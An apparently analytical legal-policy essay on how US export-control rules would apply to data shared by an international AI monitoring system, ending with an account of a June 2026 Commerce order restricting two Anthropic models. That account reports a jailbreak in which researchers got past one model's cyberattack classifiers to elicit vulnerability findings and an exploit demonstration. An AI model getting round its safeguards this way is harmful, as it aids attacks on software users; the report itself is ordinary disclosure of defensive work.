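# Export controls as a barrier to sharing AI monitoring data with rival states

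## What an international AI monitoring system would share, and what export controls restrict

An international AI monitoring system is a proposed body or network through which states would pool information about the chips, data centres and training runs behind advanced artificial intelligence. The data would include chip counts, power use, the size of training runs and reports of accidents. Export controls are national laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or technical information to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. They matter here because the system would most need the United States and China as members, and US law already restricts the technical information that may go to China.

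No government runs a pooled AI monitoring system today. The nearest thing is a limited arrangement between the US and China. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "communication channel" with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

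Researchers have produced the fuller designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports of computing use. One institute produced two of the eight, which makes the agreement slightly less significant. The comparison covers technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. A state could agree to a chip registry and then find that its own export law prevents it from supplying the data.

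### The four groups of monitoring data

The most complete description of what states would share is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, and they concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The draft is best read as an upper bound on what states would share, because a ban on large training runs needs more intrusive checks than a milder agreement would.

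The first group of data covers which AI chips exist, how many there are, where they are and who owns them. Under the draft, each state would register every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip for data centres (sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025). The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and the links between them, and states would update it every 90 days. They would also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Some of this information is already partly public. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research organisation that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the large facilities that Epoch AI identified house only 15% of the chips, so a register would add the most information about location.

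The system would also share operating data, namely the chips' power draw, heat and network traffic, and the operator's declaration of what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the main use of this data as compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the chip-hours used by verified work and check that too few remain for a forbidden training run. Network traffic helps because training a model moves far more data between chips than running a finished one does.

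The devices in this group reveal very different amounts of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, discusses power meters and network taps. A power meter records electricity use over time. A tap intercepts the data that chips send one another, including the small programs they run, so the paper proposes analyzing that data only on equipment that both sides have vetted.

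The third group, data about training runs, ranges even more widely, from a single number to nearly everything needed to repeat a run. The number is the total computation, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The draft treaty would ban new runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, which is about a week's work for sixteen H100s. Before a run between those thresholds, the state would have to report the FLOP estimate and all the training code and data, and it would provide checkpoints on request. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, so anyone who has one has a working version of the model.

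The last group consists of reports of tests and incidents. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Other states would then want to see results they could trust. For incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be one trigger for a warning. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it.

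### Who would hold the data, and who would read it

Under the draft treaty, the data goes to a central technical body that answers to a council whose first two members are the United States and China. The body must protect commercial and state secrets, but it must also give both governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, because Scher and colleagues expect each government to insist on doing its own analysis. Confidentiality would therefore shield American data from third countries and the public, but hardly at all from China.

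Inspectors would do some of the reading on site. A monitored training run could start only after inspectors representing both the United States and China, physically present at the facility, had checked which techniques the training code used and approved the run in writing. The draft forbids them to carry away storage devices or data.

Other designs give different parties access to the data. The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that monitors the nuclear test ban, sends its data to every member state. Baker and colleagues instead look for methods in which machines that both parties trust would check the raw data and report whether the declared activity was real, without anyone on the other side reading it. They acknowledge that much of this technology does not exist yet. The choice between these designs matters as much for export control as the choice of data, because the law depends on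 who gets to see the information.

### The four questions of export-control law

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and information that also have military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military goods and related technical data and allow fewer exceptions.

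An exporter working through the EAR has to answer four questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists these and a fifth, "What else do they do?", which concerns support such as financing for weapons projects. Chinese and European export law depends on the same first four questions. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions to Export Licensing Requirements* warns that if one of the answers changes, the need for a licence may change too.

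The first question for an American record in a shared chip register is how it is classified on the US control list, where each entry has a code called an ECCN. The code 3A090, for instance, covers advanced AI chips. Information has separate entries from the chips themselves, and these apply only if it meets the legal test for controlled technology (broadly, information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item). Information that is already published, or that does not count as "technology", is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and needs no classification.

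The second question is where the item is going. A chart sets each reason for control against each country, and a mark in the box means that the exporter needs a licence or must qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. The third question is who will receive the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence, so an exporter may be free to send a document to a ministry but need a licence to send it to a laboratory in the same city. The fourth question is how the item will be used, and weapons programmes are an obvious concern. The third and fourth questions still apply to items that are subject to the EAR but are not on the control list.

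These questions suit a sale with one seller, one buyer and a stated purpose, but they are hard to apply to a pooled system. One upload would go to every member of the system, and an uncertain number of people inside each government would read it. The data would be shared for checking compliance, but the sender could not enforce that purpose once an intelligence agency had a copy.

### Exports without a shipment

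Information can be exported without leaving the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as in force in April 2026, defines exports to include both sending technology abroad by any means and "releasing" it to a foreign person inside the country. A release can happen in conversation, in writing, or by letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology.

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is called a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American chatting with a Canadian in a Manhattan office. If the conversation includes controlled biological information, it is an export to Canada. The rule goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency,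 so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. It does not apply to U.S. citizens, U.S. permanent residents or people with certain protected status, such as refugees (BIS, *What is a deemed export?*). ITAR has a similar rule for military technical data.

If a Chinese inspector working under the draft treaty visited a data centre in Virginia and the operator showed him controlled source code on a screen, the operator would have exported that code to China, even if the inspector copied nothing and left with nothing. The treaty's safeguards, which include supervised access, logging and a ban on removing data, protect against theft but do not change this.

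Moving the reading room to Geneva or Vienna would not remove the problem either. When controlled technology passes to a foreigner of another nationality outside the United States, the EAR treats the release as a deemed re-export to that person's country. One of the main exemptions for staff of foreign organisations depends on screening employees for "substantive contacts" with a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. Such contacts include drawing a salary from one of these countries and continued allegiance to it. An official on loan from the Chinese government would have both, and the regulations presume that an employee with such contacts poses a risk of diversion.

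Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party holds the key, and nobody intentionally stores it in an embargoed country. A server in Geneva could therefore hold encrypted American data without an export taking place, but a server in Beijing could not. Access to the encrypted file does not count as a release, which happens only when a foreign reader opens the file. Sharing the key, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release, requires the same permission as sharing the contents.

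These problems already affect the fourth group of data. Bloomfield and colleagues describe AI companies that hire specialists, many of them Canadian, British or European, to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test transcripts can contain controlled details about pathogens, so a tester who sends them to a British colleague in California may be exporting them to Britain. Permission can take a month or more, while companies want the tests finished in weeks, and in October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House that export controls were among the obstacles to safety testing. This case is only a partial guide, because the rules in question covered information about making pathogens long before chatbots existed, and they don't cover chip counts. They are also looser for friendly countries. Much of this information can go without a licence to the 43 countries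 of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials and does not include China.

Bloomfield and colleagues note that the controls do not cover published information, but that a company's confidential test results generally do not count as published. This affects all four groups. Almost every proposal would keep the pooled data confidential among members, and so would give up the simplest way to avoid the controls.

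### Secrecy, trade secrets and the question for a pooled system

State secrecy and trade-secret law restrict some of the same information as export controls, but for different reasons. State secrecy keeps classified material from anyone without clearance, including citizens. Trade-secret law lets a company sue people who take or leak its confidential know-how, but not if it agreed to the disclosure. Export controls can apply to unclassified information even when its owner is willing to share it, depending on who receives it. For example, two American engineers can freely discuss a controlled chip process, but they may need a licence if a Chinese colleague joins them.

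The law may forbid a state or company to share a piece of monitoring data with a rival, permit it under conditions such as a licence or an exception, or not cover it at all. A serial number, a power reading, a page of training code and a warning that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network each need a separate legal assessment. Sharing in each direction also needs its own assessment, since Chinese law governs what China would upload.

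## Which chip, cluster and training data count as controlled technology under US rules

US export controls probably do not cover most of what a chip register or quarterly declaration would contain. The rules cover information that helps someone make or run a listed item, while a register mostly records where the items are and how much electricity they use. The control list plainly covers chip design files. BIS does not appear to have publicly classified the technical details that fall in between, such as network layouts and training settings.

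### What counts as "technology"

BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, in the version of August 2026, defines technology as information "necessary for" the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. An item can be a physical product or software. The information can take any form, such as a table, a photograph or a manual. The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews sensitive exports, gives exporters the same wording in its *Technology Definitions*.

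The definition covers only information "necessary" to design, build or run a chip. Suppose an American operator tells a Chinese ministry that a building in Texas holds 100,000 AI chips. The ministry may badly want to know this, perhaps for military reasons, but nobody needs it for any of those tasks. The definition has no test for how sensitive the information is or how much harm it could do. A government that wants to keep the location of its data centres secret has to use other laws, such as those on classified information.

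BIS's rule *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) made explicit that information that does not meet the definition is outside the EAR. One public comment supported this point and none opposed it.

Exporters use the label EAR99 for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list, such as an operating manual for an unlisted machine. A power reading that doesn't count as technology is not even EAR99, so the EAR's restrictions on recipient and purpose don't apply to it.

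### How much of the technology the list covers

The control list covers only part of the technology connected with a listed item. The General Technology Note limits the controls to technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of listed items, as each category of the list provides (University of Washington, *General Technology Note*).

BIS defines "required" technology narrowly, as only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance, characteristics or functions. In its example, the list controls a product if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using techniques A, B and C can't exceed 399 MHz, but can reach 400 by adding D and E. Only D and E are required technology, although the manufacturer needs all five to make the controlled product.

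AI chips have the same kind of threshold. If a company already makes chips just below the limit and then finds a circuit arrangement that takes them over it, the new arrangement is required technology. The methods it used for the weaker chips are not, even though the new chip depends on them.

The phrase "peculiarly responsible" is less clear than the example suggests. BIS proposed a definition in its 2015 draft of the same rule and asked the public whether it worked, but the definitions listed in the final version the next year did not include the phrase. The nearest official guidance is a note to a different term, "specially designed", that uses the same phrase. The note compares a garage door opener with equipment for setting off explosives electrically. Someone could use the opener's signal to set off a charge, but its range and encoding are ordinary, and it lacks the "direct and proximate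 causal relationship" to the controlled function that a purpose-built detonating device has.

Some listed items have no numerical threshold, and the test for "required" technology is easier to meet for these. BIS gives the example of military aircraft, which are listed because they were designed for military use, not because of their speed or range. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" therefore counts as "required", "regardless of significance". This will matter for AI computers, because they are listed for the chips inside them.

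### "Use" means six activities

In the EAR, "use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS has long read the "and" literally, so information is "use" technology only if it covers all six. Operating instructions alone do not qualify, but a package that also covered the other five activities would.

A note to the current definition fits this reading. Under the note, an entry that names only some of the six activities covers only those. BIS can therefore control information about a single activity by naming it, as it did for military electronics. The technology entry for them, 3E611, lists operation, installation, maintenance and other activities separately, joined by "or", so information needed only to operate a listed military device can fall under the entry. If a monitoring agreement included military computing equipment, much more of the operating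 data could need a licence.

The general definition of technology lists operation and the other activities individually, alongside "use". A guide to running an AI cluster is therefore technology subject to the EAR, even though it is not "use" technology. The exporter would not need the licence that applies to listed "use" technology, but would still have to check the recipient and the purpose.

Monitoring data about a working data centre mostly covers its operation, and a quarterly declaration would contain nothing about overhaul or refurbishing. Resident inspectors' files are harder to classify, because after several years at one site they could include installation plans, maintenance schedules, fault reports and instructions for replacing parts. The whole collection might meet the definition of "use" even though no single document would.

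### The entries for AI chips and computers

The main entry for AI chips is 3A090. The eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text as of 12 August 2026, defines the entry using a score called total processing performance. This is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold for the most tightly controlled group, 3A090.a. A chip that scores 1,600 or more also belongs to this group if its score divided by its area of advanced circuitry, in square millimetres, is at least 5.92.

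A weaker group, 3A090.b, takes in data-centre chips somewhat below these limits, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. Information has its own entries:

| Entry | What it covers | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090 | AI chips and high-bandwidth memory | None (the entry covers the chips themselves) |
| 4A090 | Computers and assemblies that contain listed AI chips | None (the entry covers the machines themselves) |
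| 3D001 | Software specially designed for 3A090 chips | Development and production |
| 3E001 | Technology for 3A090 chips | Development and production |
| 4E001 | Technology for listed computers | Development, production and use |

"Production" includes product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance. "Development" is the work that comes before production, and BIS gives design methodology and engineering analysis as examples.

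Entry 3E001 does not include "use", so information about running, checking or repairing an AI chip is outside that entry, which helps a monitoring system a great deal. Other entries in the same category do cover use, including 3E201 for certain equipment with nuclear applications and 3E991 for ordinary electronic parts, though the latter only for anti-terrorism reasons. The long-standing wording of 4E001, the entry for AI computers, also includes "use", so a document about a whole server needs more care than one about the chips in it.

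Exporting 3A090.a chips to any country requires a licence or an exception. The technology for developing or producing them needs one only for certain groups of countries, which include China but not close US partners. Showing a chip design file to a Chinese inspector would therefore probably require a licence, while showing it to a British inspector probably would not.

Two licence exceptions that often allow technology exports to friendly countries do not apply to 3A090 technology, and BIS has generally presumed that it will refuse applications to send advanced-chip technology to China. In January 2026 it moved some data-centre chips sold to China, such as Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review, but that change covered only the chips, not the technology for making them.

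One row of 3E001 requires a US licence to export technology for 3A090 chips from China or Macau to anywhere in the world, if the technology is subject to the EAR. A Chinese company whose chip design depended on American software or know-how could therefore, in theory, need permission from Washington before giving the design to inspectors in Vienna.

Technology that no entry covers can still need a licence because of its end use. The end-use rules define a "supercomputer" as a system that can do at least 200 quadrillion single-precision operations a second, or 100 quadrillion double-precision ones, within about 41,600 cubic feet. Large AI clusters easily meet this threshold. For example, 2,000 chips would reach the single-precision figure if each did 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The rules might cover an American engineer's advice on repairing a monitoring device inside a large Chinese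 cluster, but a declaration about a cluster in Texas does nothing for a Chinese supercomputer.

### A quarterly declaration, field by field

Take a declaration for a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 30% of capacity for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the cluster performed

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.30 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

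Each chip is roughly as fast as an H100. If the quoted speed is for 16-bit numbers, the chip scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, more than three times the threshold for 3A090.a. If it is for 8-bit numbers, the chip scores 8,000, still well above the threshold. The servers that contain the chips fall under 4A090. A single training run that used all of these chips would have exceeded the ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues more than two hundred times over.

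Everything in the declaration concerns controlled hardware, but this does not make the declaration controlled. The table gives an interpretation of how the definitions apply to each field, since there seems to be no official ruling on a declaration of this kind.

| Field | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Outside | An address does not help anyone make or run a chip |
| Chip model and count | Outside | Identifies the product but does not explain it |
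| Serial numbers | Outside | Labels, unless they encode manufacturing data |
| Power draw | Outside | A measurement of the machine's condition |
| Total operations | Outside | A result of running the chips |
| Network layout | Doubtful | A detailed plan could help someone build a listed computer |
| Firmware attestation logs | Outside or doubtful | Depends on whether they include diagnostic data |
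| Training configuration | Doubtful | Technology for a model, which may or may not be a listed item |
| Hashes of weights | Outside | Nobody can rebuild the weights from them |
| Chip design files | Controlled | Development and production technology under 3E001 |
| Source code of the security module | Controlled or doubtful | Depends mainly on its encryption functions |

**Site, model, count and serial numbers.** The list controls chips by their performance, but a chip model's performance figure is a specification that manufacturers advertise. Under the notes to 3A090, exporters must assume the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Chip factories can also rely on the designer's data sheet to show that a product is below the limits. Learning that a chip scores 16,000 therefore gives a reader no more information about how to build one than the advertisement does.

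An unreleased chip is different because its register entry might include engineering specifications that the designer has shown to nobody, and BIS mentions specifications as a form of technology. Even then, a performance target would help a rival much less than knowing how to reach it. An entry with just a model name and a count would be safe.

A register of AI chip serial numbers would allow others to estimate how many chips a company makes, much as Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank output from the serial numbers on captured tanks. Production figures are commercially valuable, but they do not show anyone how to produce a chip. The register could count as controlled technology if each serial number encoded the chip's wafer, its position on the wafer and its test grade, since a large set of those would start to reveal the factory's yield. A register could avoid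 the problem by giving each chip a new random number.

**Power draw and total operations.** The best official support for sharing these figures comes from the rules on spacecraft telemetry. Satellites constantly report their temperatures, currents, voltages and battery charge to the ground. A note in the eCFR text excludes data limited to a spacecraft's health, operational status, measurements or raw sensor output from the definition of technology. Converting the raw readings into engineering units or encrypting them does not change this. In the 2016 rule, BIS also added telemetry to the EAR's general list of exclusions.

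A data centre's power and temperature readings are the same kind of information, so the analogy is strong, but the note applies to the spacecraft category of the list, and there is no equivalent note for chips or computers. The basic definition supports the same conclusion, because operating a cluster in Shenzhen does not require knowing that a cluster in Texas used 80 megawatts on a particular day.

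The total of 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations is easier still, because a reader can't work back from it to the four numbers that produced it. Half as many chips working at 60% of capacity would give the same total.

A statement that a cluster's network links chips in groups of 72 at a given speed is a system description, which the EAR exclude if it is non-proprietary. A full wiring plan with switch settings and cable routes is more like a set of instructions. The EAR's term "production" includes integration and assembly, so such a plan could be technology for producing a listed computer.

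It is less clear whether the wiring plan is *required* technology. On one reading it isn't, because the list measures performance chip by chip and a network doesn't raise any individual chip's score. The wiring plan would then be like the techniques that don't count in the 400 MHz example. The military aircraft example supports the other reading. If the controlled characteristic of an AI computer is that it contains listed chips, then any know-how peculiar to building computers around those chips could be required, however minor. Both readings fit the text. A designer of the monitoring system could reduce the risk by asking for the number of chips in each group and the total bandwidth, and leaving the wiring plan at the site. Network equipment may also have to meet the separate tests in the telecommunications category.

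**Firmware attestation logs.** Firmware is the low-level software built into a device. In attestation, the chip produces a signed statement of which firmware it is running. Inspectors would use this to check that nobody had disabled a monitoring function. A basic log contains a device identifier, a time, a short code that identifies the firmware version and a digital signature. Such logs are status reports, comparable to the "command responses" that the spacecraft note lists as housekeeping data.

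In practice, logs tend to collect other material too. If an attestation fails, the device may record error traces, memory contents or even parts of the firmware, which engineers use to find and repair faults. This material is closer to technology for maintenance and repair. It would still fall outside 3E001, which does not cover technology for use, but the software entries might apply to any firmware in the log. The log should also leave out decryption keys.

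The training configuration field would list details such as model size, the amount of data processed in each step and how the operator split the work among the chips. These details don't show how to make a chip. They might help someone run a large cluster efficiently, but operation is only one of the six activities in the definition of "use".

The configuration is more clearly information for developing another item, the model. Software is an item under the EAR, so the configuration is probably technology. Which entry applies depends on the status of the model, and US policy on models and their weights has changed separately from its policy on chips. If no entry covers the model, the configuration is EAR99 and needs no licence for an ordinary recipient in China. The total number of operations gives inspectors a measure of scale without these complications.

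A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A hash of them is a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long, that changes completely if a single weight changes. An inspector can use it to check that the model in a building is the one a company declared earlier. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so it would not help a rival build the model.

**Chip design files** are the clearest case of controlled technology. A complete set of designs for a chip with a total processing performance of 16,000 contains whatever takes the chip past the 4,800 threshold, so 3E001 applies and sending the files to China needs a licence.

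Some individual design files might not be controlled. For example, a design for an ordinary input and output circuit that the company also uses in weaker chips would not be "required". Entry 3E905 controls manufacturing technology for the newest kind of transistor, and its notes exclude an integrated circuit's physical layout file. That exclusion applies only to 3E905 and not to 3E001, so the layout of a listed AI chip can still need a licence. These controls should have little effect on a monitoring system, because counting chips and measuring their work does not need the design files. Inspectors would want them mainly to look for hidden functions in the hardware.

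China would have good reason to ask for the source code of the chip's security module, which would sign the attestation logs, since a hidden flaw could let the owner forge the reports. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat source code as software, which has its own set of entries. Code that encrypts data is likely to fall under the encryption controls, and the entry for AI chips refers readers to encryption software for such chips. If the module only proves its identity and does not conceal any data, there is a better case that its code falls outside those controls, because the EAR define authentication separately. Verification and export control conflict most directly over this code, because the code that would let China trust the reports could also show it how American chips protect themselves.

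An operator that needed certainty could ask BIS to formally classify a sample declaration. Governments negotiating a pooled system could do this before fixing the reporting form, since one ruling on the doubtful fields would settle for every operator using the form whether those fields are controlled.

### Could operating data add up to know-how?

The table treats each field separately, but a critic could object that an intelligence agency would combine them. In biology, Bloomfield and colleagues write that a model trained entirely on public data can produce combinations that go beyond any single source, and that these "may constitute new controlled information". If harmless facts about pathogens can add up to controlled technology, perhaps harmless facts about chips can too.

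The amount of detail in the data makes a large difference. A quarterly declaration gives one figure for the cluster's total operations, whereas one power reading per second from each of its 100,000 chips would produce about 780 billion readings over the same quarter. From data like that, an expert might work out how the operator divides a training run among its chips, how often it saves its progress, which machines fail and at what temperature. If the serial numbers also identified manufacturing batches, the expert could compare failure rates between batches. The EAR count inspection, testing and quality assurance as production, so a critic could call that comparison production technology.

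The critic can also cite the spacecraft note for the opposite conclusion. BIS expressly excluded satellite telemetry, which suggests that the status of such data was at least open to argument without a note, and no such note exists for data centres.

The words "necessary" and "required" in the definitions count against this reading. Information "necessary" for a process is information that someone needs to carry it out, and data that only lets a clever analyst guess at the process falls well short of that. Failure rates are also hard to call "required", because they help a manufacturer make a chip more reliable but do not raise its score above 4,800. BIS separates improvements in reliability from changes in basic performance in its rules on "specially designed", though that distinction may not carry over. The satellite note is also worded as a statement of what the definition of technology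 covers, so it looks more like a clarification than a concession.

Quarterly totals contain too little information to count as technology under the rules. The case for control is stronger for second-by-second records from individual chips, and strongest for an analyst's report that used those records to explain how an American company kept 100,000 chips working together. Such a report could be technology even if none of the underlying readings were. BIS has not ruled on when a collection of operating data becomes technology, and Bloomfield and colleagues have asked for similar guidance on safety tests.

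A pooled system would avoid most of this uncertainty if it kept raw readings at the data centre and sent out only totals. But it would be less able to detect cheating, because the fine detail that might reveal an operator's methods also shows whether the operator's account of a training run is true.

### Why publishing can be easier than sharing in confidence

The 2016 rule treats unclassified technology as published, and so outside the EAR, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Technology can be published through a library, a patent, an open conference or a public website, or by sending a manuscript to a journal editor under conditions set out in the rule. Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a book remains published even though readers may not copy it.

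Suppose an operator's detailed network plan is controlled technology. Under this rule, the operator needs a licence to email the plan to a Chinese inspector who has promised to keep it secret, but not to post it on a public website, where the inspector can download it. The plan stays controlled because of the promise of secrecy, even though both governments would regard that promise as a safeguard. Sharing the plan through a portal open to officials from every country would also require a licence, because the public could not use the portal.

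When BIS drafted the rule, one commenter called posting on the internet a "loophole", since a site might be obscure and the material might stay up only briefly. Another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS replied that published technology is still outside the EAR. This makes some sense, because a licence can do little to keep information from one country when anyone in the world can read it.

The exclusion does not apply to classified information, and other laws cover posting material that belongs to someone else. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, which could include the source code of a security module. Under an old distinction that BIS kept, a printed book containing encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is.

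Publication would therefore be useful for only a few fields. Chip counts and power totals don't need it, because they are probably already outside the definition of controlled technology. Companies would never publish chip design files, which are among their most valuable property. Publication could help with simplified network plans and training settings, if operators were willing to let competitors see them. Governments might be more reluctant than companies, since a hostile state or terrorist group could use a public list of sites to find them.

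A second exclusion covers fundamental research, and dates from a presidential directive of 1985. BIS now defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the results are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly delays publication to protect a patent, or checks that the paper does not reveal information the sponsor supplied in confidence.

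Results lose the fundamental research exclusion if the researchers or their employer decide to keep them private. They are then subject to the EAR like any other technology, but can regain the exclusion if all restrictions on publishing them later end. A company's records of its own commercial training run will almost never qualify. Records from a university project that trained a model in order to publish the method probably would, including the training configuration.

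The research exclusion may be most useful for developing monitoring methods. American and Chinese scientists could work together on estimating the size of a training run from power readings, and could exchange drafts and results without a licence as long as they were free to publish. BIS has confirmed that the licensing rules for organisations on the Entity List don't cover such results either. But the exclusion would no longer apply if the two governments asked the scientists to keep the method secret to prevent evasion. It also does not cover controlled technology that the team receives to do the work. A Chinese co-author could read the whole paper but might need a licence to see the chip maker's confidential manuals that the American authors used.

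## The June 2026 US order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models

BIS has never settled how the EAR apply to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department still restricted foreign access to two of them through a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and withdrew the restriction eighteen days later. The order did not concern monitoring data, but it cut off a foreign government's testers in the middle of their work, and it rested on a legal theory that could stop an inspector from using a model at all.

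### From the 12 June letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked what looked like requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners for defensive cybersecurity.

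Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The finding reached the US government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, claimed that the finding amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But in Anthropic's tests, every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

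Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on 12 June. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, quotes the main sentence from a copy Bloomberg saw. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order expressly included deemed exports, so it applied even to foreign engineers working in Anthropic's American offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

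The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models at the time and lost access (TNW's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

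On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The licence requirement still applied to everyone else, and nothing changed for Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

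He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models. It is unclear which of these persuaded officials. Some earlier users of Mythos 5 did not regain access immediately when the licence requirement ended. That day, Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of US organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over access for its international partners.

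### How one letter creates a licence requirement

Most EAR controls are public, so two companies selling the same item to the same buyer face the same licence requirements. An "is informed" letter is a private notice from BIS to one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the published draft and public comments that normally precede a rule. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

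BIS can also issue an "is informed" letter without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The requirement lasts until BIS revises or cancels it in another letter (HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*).

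The June letter cited two legal grounds. The first was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be diverted to a "military-intelligence" use or user (roughly, the intelligence arms of certain foreign armed forces). This rule applies to a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The second was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

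Lawyers were struck by how far the order went beyond its first ground. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries became a worldwide ban that covered a Canadian programmer and a British civil servant. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026, republished by Mondaq), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

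The government could respond that it needs a wide control because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Canada, and a provider that can't verify nationality can't keep him out by blocking China alone. That argument would apply to almost any online service, though. The second ground isn't limited to a list of countries, which may be why Lutnick cited it as well.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

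The government had tried to control models once before, through the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. The rule added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091 and capped chip exports country by country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*).

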